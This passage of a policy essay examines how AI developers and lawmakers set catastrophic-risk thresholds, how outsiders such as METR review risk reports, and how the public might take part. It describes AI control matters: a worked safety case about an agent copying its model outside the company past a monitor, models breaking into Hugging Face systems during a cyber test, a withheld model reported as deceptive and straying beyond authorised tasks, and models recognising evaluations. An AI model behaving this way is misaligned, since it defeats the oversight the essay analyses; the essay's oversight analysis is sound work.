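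The chest-pain case has many more victims and fits the definitions worst. It involves no single incident and no cause on California's list. Five thousand deaths would meet OpenAI's threshold for severity, but the company only tracks dangers that are also plausible, measurable, "net new" (impossible with the tools of 2021), and either instantaneous or irremediable. Bad medical advice causes harm slowly, and the developer could retrain the model, so OpenAI would not track it. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it did not meet these criteria, and said it would deal with that risk through other policies.

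A more basic mismatch is that these frameworks address what a model becomes able to do, whereas the chatbot kills people because it is not good enough at medicine. Even under the EU's broad definition, a lawyer for the developer could argue that the harm isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. Ordinary product safety law may deal with it better, and developers could reasonably say that a framework for catastrophes should not cover everything. But if the public hears that a model poses no catastrophic risk, it should know that nobody has looked for this kind of harm.

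A model that evades its developer's control is the hardest case. California includes this in its list of causes, but it counts only if there is also a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, so someone has to predict what the model will do next. The EU code lists loss of control as a risk in its own right, so developers have to assess it even if they can't say how anyone would die. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model's ability to survive and replicate on its own is only a "research category", and if OpenAI finds that ability, it plans to start tracking it. OpenAI's newer document for regulators has tiers for loss of control, but the company calls most of them exploratory.

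Something somewhat like the third case has already happened. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody died, so the incident was far below every threshold measured in deaths. OpenAI nevertheless stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its engineers evidently thought the lack of deaths was a poor measure of how serious the incident was.

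### How bad, how likely and how capable

When people call an AI model a catastrophic risk, they often conflate how bad an outcome would be, how likely it is, and whether the model's capabilities make it possible. A pilot is able to crash an airliner into a city, which would be terrible, but passengers still board because it is so unlikely.

The American laws specify how severe an outcome must be but are vague about how likely it must be. A "foreseeable and material" risk of 51 deaths is a catastrophic risk, but a developer has to guess whether a 1 in 10,000 chance is material. Neither state has an equivalent of the frequency in HSE's criterion for large industrial accidents. In its document for regulators, OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of most of these risks and keeps them within "acceptable levels", but it doesn't specify those levels.

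In practice, developers rely mainly on the third judgement. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing danger, and a model at the "Critical" level creates an unprecedented kind of danger. The same levels reappear as tiers in the document for regulators, which describes the top level for cyberattacks and biological weapons in almost the same words. Yet the two documents' thresholds for severe harm differ by a factor of at least 40 in the number of victims. A legislature could therefore halve or double the number of deaths in its definition of catastrophe without changing how OpenAI treats any model.

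GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level for cybersecurity. By 1 September, it was sure that Astra had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In the same post, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. The model came out two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

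OpenAI based the rating on its own evaluation, which combined automated benchmarks with expert-led assessments. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. In the expert-led assessments, Astra also found and exploited unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system.

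This is strong evidence about capability, but much weaker evidence about the other two judgements. The benchmark results reflect special access for defensive cybersecurity work, not the version OpenAI offers by default. The chance of a real attack depends on who can use the model, whether it refuses, and whether the target's staff notice in time. The severity depends on the target, since the same skill could expose a shop's customer list or shut down a region's hospitals. OpenAI can therefore be right both that Astra is Critical and that it was safe enough to release, but these tests support only the first claim. Checking the second requires examining the safeguards.

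The Critical rating also tested whether OpenAI would follow its own rules. Under its 2025 framework, the company had to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards for that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticised the framework at the time for still not specifying these safeguards. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

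OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It described new safeguards in blog posts. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* shows that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices on 28 September, more than three weeks after Astra went on sale. OpenAI did slow down, at some disadvantage to itself, but it decided what the Critical level required while it had a Critical model waiting for release, which writing thresholds in advance should prevent.

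### Should companies or the public set the thresholds?

The best argument for leaving thresholds to companies is that they know their models. OpenAI's staff had access to Astra months before any legislator could have heard of it, and they could commission expert tests that a ministry would struggle to design. Companies can also act faster than legislatures. OpenAI went from its first worrying results to a public warning within days, whereas New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, will take effect about eighteen months later. Every serious model might well have passed a capability threshold written into a 2025 statute by the time the law applied.

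Companies also don't always judge in their own favour. The Dukakis Institute, which wants a public registry of dangerous capabilities, grants that OpenAI's disclosure was unusually good and included facts against the company's own interest. But it objects that "Critical" is "OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI", so outsiders cannot compare the rating with another developer's.

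The conflict of interest is nevertheless serious. A company that rates its model Critical has to delay a product while its competitors sell theirs, and the people who decide the rating work for that company. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that in July, weeks before the Astra rating, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Either way, no outsider could have stopped such a reorganisation. The company also did not have to tell the government about Astra's delay. A White House official told Axios that it did so voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

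OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor, and conclude that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased. This makes sense for one company, since holding back a model does little good when anyone can get a similar one elsewhere. But if every developer had such a clause, the least careful developer would influence how much risk everyone else bore.

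Expertise also matters less for some of the three judgements than for others. An engineer at OpenAI knows far more than a voter about whether a model can break into a hospital's network, but has no special knowledge of whether 60 deaths are a catastrophe, or whether 5,000 scattered deaths matter less than 60 in one place. Those are value judgements, and the people who might die have at least as good a claim to make them as the engineer does. The argument from speed is also weak here, because the number of deaths people consider catastrophic does not change with every new model.

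It would therefore make sense to divide the work. A legislature could define the harms that count and the highest probability of each that it will tolerate. Developers could propose the capability thresholds that correspond to those limits and revise them as models improve, and a public institute could test the models and reject thresholds that are too lax. Current laws do only part of this. California has set a level of harm but no probability, and the EU has described the harms but lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable.

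In a policy statement, OpenAI promises to work with other developers on voluntary standards, and to advocate compatible international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop". Standards written by the companies alone would make the ratings easier to compare, but would not give anyone outside the industry a say in how many deaths are too many.

Public decisions have their own weaknesses, as New York's bargaining with the industry showed. A government might also set the threshold too high to stay ahead of a rival country, or leave harms it causes itself out of the definition, as the exclusion for federal activity suggests. But legislators have to vote on a definition in public, and voters who think 50 deaths is the wrong number can find out who chose it and try to replace them.

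## How could outsiders check that precautions are adequate?

Before OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on sale, it judged its precautions adequate, meaning that they reduced the risk to an acceptable level. That conclusion was public, but to check it, an outsider would also need to know what standard OpenAI had applied, what evidence it had, and what the best objections were.

### What an open judgement would contain

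A developer that wanted outsiders to be able to check its judgement would publish these things:

- *A criterion fixed in advance.* The developer states before testing what result would count as failure. Otherwise it can look at the results and then choose a standard that they meet.
- *A safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides the conclusion into separate claims, so that a critic can point to the one that fails.
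- *Recorded dissent.* The developer prints the objections of staff and reviewers who disagreed, with its answers.
- *A reason for each redaction.* Readers learn what kind of material is missing, why, and whether the conclusion depends on it.
- *A named decision-maker*, whom other people can question afterwards.
- *A date for review*, because both the models and the people trying to misuse them change.

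A developer could do all this and still be wrong, but outsiders would then have a fair chance of finding the mistake.

### A small safety case

Safety cases come from industries where one accident can kill many people. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. The operator has to argue that its installation is safe, and the regulator looks for weaknesses in the argument.

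Suppose an AI developer wants an agent to repair faults in the company's own software overnight, with nobody watching. The developer expects the agent to make 100,000 repairs a year. The danger is that the agent might send a copy of its model to a computer outside the company. Before testing, the developer sets the criterion that the chance of this must be below 1 in 1,000 a year. It then makes three claims.

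| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely tries to copy itself | No attempts in 3,000 test repairs that gave it an easy chance | At most about 1 attempt in 1,000 repairs |
| A monitoring program stops most attempts | It stopped 990 of 1,000 attempts that outside testers staged | About 1 attempt in 100 gets past the monitor |
| The company's network stops the rest | No copy got out in 200 trials with the monitor switched off | At most about 1.5 in 100 of these get out |

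Finding no attempts in 3,000 tests doesn't prove that the agent never tries. By a common rule of thumb, if something has not happened in *n* trials, one can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below 3/*n*. Here that is 1 in 1,000, so there could be 100 attempts in a year's repairs. The expected number of successful escapes a year could therefore be as high as

100,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 3/200 = 0.015,

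or about one in 67 years. This is 15 times the limit, so the developer has not shown that its precautions are adequate, even though no copy ever got out in testing. It could run more than 3,000 trials of the network instead of 200, or limit the agent to about 6,000 repairs a year.

The rest of the document could be short. It would include an engineer's objection that the outside testers staged their attempts by hand and that a real agent would be more inventive, followed by the developer's plan to test this. The developer would withhold the details of the ten attempts that got past the monitor, because they would help an attacker, but an outside reviewer who had read them would confirm that there were ten. The head of security would sign the decision, which would expire after six months or as soon as the company gave the agent a more capable model.

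Critics can now question specific assumptions. Multiplying the numbers assumes that the precautions fail independently, but an agent clever enough to fool the monitor might also wait for a night when the network is misconfigured. The first claim assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does at work.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar structure on a much larger scale. Its argument about misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, has eight numbered claims. One is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, unnoticed by the company, is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to go wrong, the way it trained these models, and the results of its alignment tests. Two of these arguments show only that such misalignment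 is "somewhat unlikely".

Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness, and these might share one. If models can recognise a test, that could explain both why the newest models passed their alignment tests and why earlier models have a good record.

Experience with earlier models is also risky to rely on. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that a type that had flown for about thirty years must be safe. Anthropic has a much shorter record with its models than the air force had with the Nimrod.

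### What drug regulators do

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already judges hard cases partly in the open. Before deciding on a new drug, it can convene a committee of outside experts. The FDA publishes the manufacturer's evidence and its own staff's analysis before the meeting. The members question the manufacturer and FDA staff in public, vote individually and give their reasons. The FDA makes the final decision and need not follow the vote.

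The record is useful even when the agency overrules the committee, as it did with aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen. The company had stopped two large trials early because the drug seemed to be failing, then analysed more of the data and found a benefit in one of them. Some FDA reviewers were impressed, but one of the agency's statisticians objected, and the FDA published the objections along with the other papers. In November 2020 the committee voted on whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain, and nobody voted yes.

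In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway because it removed amyloid plaques from the brain, which the agency considered reasonably likely to help patients. Three members of the committee resigned, and Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024. The committee had not prevented a doubtful approval, but the public could see that the statistician had dissented and that the FDA had gone against its advisers, relying on a criterion they had not voted on.

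Much of this would work for AI. A developer or regulator could publish the evidence before a decision, put each reviewer's opinion on record, and explain any departure from the advice. Trade secrets need not prevent this, because the FDA sees confidential data and can close part of a meeting. The main thing missing is the FDA's power to refuse approval, since an outside evaluator of an AI model can usually only write a review. AI models also change much faster than drugs. A drug remains the same molecule throughout years of trials, but a developer may replace its model within weeks, so an AI committee would probably have to spend more time on a company's general safeguards than on any one model.

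### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

In 2026, outsiders could follow one determination about the speed of AI research unusually closely. If AI does more and more of the work of building better AI, new models will arrive faster, leaving less time to test each one. Anthropic's safety framework therefore has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the version in force since July. The threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if it is plausible that the cause is AI's contribution rather than faster growth in computing power or some other input.

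Cotra wrote in a personal capacity but works at METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models and has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the risks from automated research under an earlier version of the threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the report's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees and was not adequately supported. METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and its own research had shown how badly people answer such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

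In April, Anthropic attributed the unusually large advance in its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to human researchers and not to AI. It based this on interviews with the people involved, and acknowledged that its most direct piece of evidence was also the one it was least able to substantiate in public.

The August report appeared on the 14th and covered the period to 15 July, so Anthropic was applying a threshold that had taken effect that month. In the public version, the company reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private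 figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

The figure was 1.97, which is less than two, but few readers of the public version would have guessed that it was so close. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning.

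### METR's November assessment

METR published that review on 5 November together with a much larger study. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff examined Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

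The main measurement used an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and that it is uncertain how far this evidence applies to messier work.

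Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic staff told METR that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Engineers who set up experiments faster do not necessarily learn more from them.

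Much of the reasoning behind these conclusions is secret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to leave out. It acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

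In a reply on X, Anthropic co-founder and responsible scaling officer Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made its work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up (AP, 2026). This is a serious safety argument as well as a commercial one, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the race worse. But it applies to almost any evidence of acceleration, so the public would have the least information when AI research was speeding up the most.

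Early in November, Anthropic had told investors in its stock-market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, the company said it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

The public thus learned of an important safety determination from a document written for investors. That may be partly because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. People who might be harmed by faster AI development have no comparable right to sue over a misleading risk report.

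### What an outsider could reconstruct

An outsider could read both conditions of the threshold, follow the order of events, and see METR's estimates, how uncertain they were, and that the team was not unanimous. The trend was harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue for a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace. The case for continuing acceleration depends partly on models that Anthropic did not release. METR had those models' scores but did not try the models itself.

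Anthropic redacted the reasons METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, so outsiders could not check them. It also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow research down again. Nobody outside could test Anthropic's expectations of future models, although METR saw forecasts for one.

Even with all the evidence, people could disagree about whether Anthropic had met the threshold. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to

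1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

times the old rate. That is enough if AI only has to be the main cause of a rough doubling, but not if AI has to account for the whole doubling by itself. Cotra reads the policy in the first way and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The comparison period matters too. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, and the policy calls for comparison with the *fastest* earlier rate, so METR's baseline may make the acceleration look larger than the policy's would.

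When the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, more data may not show in time whether the threshold has been crossed, so a criterion needs a rule for doubtful cases. OpenAI in effect applied such a rule in August, when it issued a warning about GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. Under the same rule, Anthropic would have had to announce publicly in August that it might have crossed its threshold, as it stated in its private report.

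### How independent was the reviewer?

The terms of METR's work have varied a good deal. For a pilot report in 2025, Anthropic gave METR all the redacted text and asked it whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was a step towards outside scrutiny, but METR warned that its methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review. A review can also lead to changes. After METR (2026) assessed a February report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic sent it a revised version in March, which METR expected the company to publish in similar form.

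When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, which METR then approved. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have stopped them from publishing. Anthropic made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions. But a reviewer who knows that the company can block publication may soften a criticism without being asked, and readers cannot tell whether this has happened.

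The terms for the November study were better. Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR controlled its own conclusions and could tell readers when a finding depended on something missing. Even so, METR published less evidence than it had in the spring. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies had withheld almost nothing that mattered to the conclusions. METR had deeper access in November, but this included confidential information it could not share.

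### Decisions to hold a model back

When a developer decides that its precautions are not yet adequate, outsiders still have reason to check that decision, even though an unnecessary delay is far less dangerous than a premature release. If they don't know what standard the model failed, they can't tell whether the next model met that standard or the company lowered it.

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

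This was a costly decision, and the public learned of it within weeks, along with the general reason. But "company standards" is not a public criterion. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for a model's capabilities, whereas this model failed because of its behaviour. Outsiders could have confirmed the failure only if OpenAI had published the tests, the pass mark and the model's scores. The same information would have helped when the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. That model may well have behaved much better, but outsiders had no earlier score from OpenAI for comparison.

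Anthropic's delay came two months later and affected training, which most people would never have known about. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted this. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

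In this case the dates were public, but it is less clear what has to be true before training starts. A company can wait six weeks without becoming any safer. "Until the filters improve" is closer to a criterion, but it needs a number, such as the share of dangerous requests the filters must catch. Smaller-scale research also continued during the delay. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that a delay of at least 42 days would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This modelled figure could be quite wrong, but someone who heard "six weeks" would have expected a larger effect.

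Anthropic had also decided not to release the internal model it called Model 2 in its August report, but Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was not slowing development broadly. Withholding a model from customers does not reduce the risks of using it inside the company, where it can help build its successor.

### Promises that a company can rewrite

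A criterion fixed in advance is of limited use if the developer can change it when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's first safety framework, in 2023, committed the company to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It kept a framework with regular risk reports, but made a pause depend much more on what other developers did.

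Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence over laws, customers and industry practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds the same reasoning in the company's documents for investors. Anthropic would admit outside evaluators without waiting for other developers to do the same, but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. It also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if its efforts to use AI to build better AI failed.

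This argument has some force. A developer that dropped out of the race would delay AI only slightly, and its safety researchers would no longer have the most capable models to study. But the argument is very hard to test, because nobody can observe what competitors would have done, and every developer can make the same argument about the others. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic made the promise in 2023, when it already had competitors. An outsider who relied on that promise would have been right to feel let down.

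On 18 November, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). The organisers also cited the February change. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #86*, 2026).

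Some signatories want faster development, so it is very unlikely that all of them meant Anthropic should pause. They seem to have agreed that the company's reputation for safety was better than its conduct justified.

In Anthropic's defence, Amodei had been calling on the whole industry to slow down since September, and the company had given METR access that METR called unprecedented. Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic announced a delay that no competitor had agreed to match. That was more than its competitive rationale required, though much less than it promised in 2023. Anthropic may be more careful than its rivals and still not be safe. The statement is about whether it is safe, while much of the company's defence is about how it compares with its rivals.

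A published promise has some value even if the company can rewrite it, because everyone can see the change. If Anthropic had never published its commitment, its critics could not have quoted it. California's law adds a little by requiring large developers to publish their reasons for any material change. A company could bind itself more tightly by announcing changes six months ahead, or by letting an outside body veto them. But this would also make bad rules harder to fix, and some early rules about AI have aged badly.

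### The limits of openness

Some information should stay secret. For example, a full account of how a model's safeguards against biological weapons failed would help others get past them. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic's two grounds for redacting text were that it could directly increase the risk of misuse, and that it could reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree the public benefit did not justify. The second ground requires someone to weigh the company's interest against the public's, and at present the company mostly does this itself.

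Outside reviewers and legislatures can each do part of the checking. Mowshowitz accepts that without redactions there would have been no METR report, but suggests that Congress should want to see the whole text. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed a subpoena, which would compel Anthropic to hand over documents. Elected representatives with access to the full evidence could at least report whether the public version gave a fair impression of it. A company that knew they might ask for the evidence would also be less tempted to describe a factor of 1.97 as "not yet by a factor of 2".

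Access to documents does not help if the tests are misleading. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. By December the UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), had found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Testers therefore had few cases in which to see how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, though the finding doesn't prove that suspicion made it behave better.

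More tests of the same kind would not solve this problem, and publishing them could make it worse, because future models may learn them from their training data. Developers can instead study records of how models behave in ordinary work, and outside reviewers can check samples of those records. In the small safety case above, the developer would have to rely less on the agent's good behaviour in 3,000 test repairs and more on the monitor and the network, which have to work whether or not the agent suspects it is being tested.

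Openness may not increase trust either. Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues (2013), in *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government*, ran experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea and found that transparency had little effect on trust and sometimes reduced it. The amount of detail can matter. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied 103 students on an online course whose marks an algorithm had adjusted. For students who got lower marks than they expected, a short explanation of the procedure restored trust, but adding the raw marks and the calculations removed that gain. Neither study was about catastrophe, and people may want more detail when their lives are at stake. Still, a 186-page risk report is unlikely to reassure many people who are already suspicious of AI companies.

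Honest disclosure can also damage a company. In the August report, Anthropic revealed that between May 2025 and April 2026 it had not run its filters against biological weapons on some of its contractors' conversations with its models. The Next Web responded with *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. But Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of risk reports, writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that his opinion of the company improved moderately because it had admitted so much that it did not have to, provided that it was not leaving out the worst.

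Both reactions are reasonable. People should trust a company less when they learn that it left a safeguard off for eleven months, and a risk report that lowers their trust for that reason has worked as intended. But a competitor with the same fault could keep quiet and avoid the bad publicity. As long as such disclosures are voluntary, companies that make them will look worse than companies that don't, so outsiders need a way to find the same faults at every developer.

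## How can the affected public take part in the decision?

Published evidence lets outsiders criticise a developer's decision but doesn't give them a part in making it. The methods that could include them in the decision differ mainly in what happens when people say no.

| Method | Who takes part | The question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | A sample of the population | What do you think now? | Nobody has to do anything |
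| Consultation | Volunteers, or people the organiser recruits | What do you think of this plan? | The organiser decides, sometimes giving reasons |
| Citizens' assembly | A small group picked by lottery | What do you recommend, having heard the evidence? | A government may have promised to reply, but rarely to obey |
| Community agreement | An organised group with bargaining power | Will you accept these terms? | The company improves its offer, leaves, or relies on its permit |
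| Referendum | The voters of one place | Yes or no to one proposal? | The result binds if the law says so |
| Legislation | Voters, through their representatives | Which rules should apply to everyone? | Developers within the law's reach must comply |

The methods near the bottom bind a company most tightly, but only within one contract, town or country. They therefore suit decisions about a data centre much better than decisions about a risk to the whole world.

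### Polls across many countries

Polls show that most Americans want slower AI development, but this has not obliged any developer to slow down. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, runs a more ambitious kind of poll. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds, in which more than 6,000 people in 70 countries answered questions and gave their reasons through an AI-assisted interface. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* describes a round on AI agents, in which nearly half wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps, and most held the builders primarily accountable, ahead of users or regulators. An eighth round was about how to share the wealth that AI creates.

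These dialogues reach people in countries where no large developer has an office, but no company or government has to act on the answers. The project is meant to influence developers through Weval, which *A global snapshot of trust and AI* describes as a way for anyone to help measure how AI affects people. Developers can use or ignore these measurements, so it is hard to trace a change in any model back to the participants.

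### What developers did with the public's advice

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project let members of the public draft rules for a model. Anthropic trained its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that an AI grader used to choose between possible responses. Until then, Anthropic's staff had written the list.

For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. On a website called Polis, participants voted on rules for a chatbot and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and ideas they considered irrelevant or infeasible, leaving 275 statements.

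The software had sorted participants by their votes into two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. To choose between statements, the researchers estimated how likely a member of each group was to agree, and multiplied the two figures:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

Statements needed a score of at least 0.723 to be kept, which takes about 85 per cent agreement in both groups. Suppose 90 per cent of the larger group like a rule, but only 40 per cent of the smaller one do. About 72 per cent of all participants support the rule, but it fails because it scores only 0.36 (0.9 × 0.4). *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That description is only partly accurate, because the score protects a minority that votes together, though not one scattered across both groups, as people who stammer might be.

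About half the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The researchers then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. Both did equally well at language and maths. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories, though Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* calls the difference small.

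The experiment left out people who had not recently read about or discussed generative AI, because pilot participants had been confused. This made the results more usable, but it excluded many people who do not use AI but are affected by it. The participants also had no say in whether Anthropic should build its next model.

In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the public exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3, a commercial product. But in January 2026 the company published a new, much longer constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). It lists Anthropic employees and several Claude models among its authors, and thanks external reviewers for their feedback. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, complains that the new text neither mentions the 2023 experiment nor uses its lessons. Abiri leaves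 out the Claude 3 principle, but is right that publishing a constitution does not give the public any authority over it.

OpenAI began by paying others to design the methods, giving ten teams $100,000 each in 2023. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that opinions often changed from one day to the next, and that people recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI. One team produced guidelines that more than 72 per cent of Democrats, Independents and Republicans alike supported, even on vaccine information. But in that team's sessions, a few people always felt strongly that an assistant should not refuse certain questions, and the majority outvoted them. A clause calling for regular policy updates had 85 per cent support on average. The program's immediate results were prototypes and a new team at OpenAI.

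For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank possible answers to sensitive prompts, then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. An AI model that ranked the same answers according to the Spec agreed with people about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI had already trained that model on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec.

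OpenAI changed its rules in response to the public's answers. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Participants also wanted the models to write more tailored political content and erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI refused the first request because it could allow individual targeting on a large scale, and deferred the second.

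The refusal on political content may well have been right, since participants compared a few possible answers to one prompt at a time and had little reason to think about tailored messages being produced by the million. But OpenAI did not check its final proposals with them. It also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the most important rules.

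### Assemblies picked by lottery

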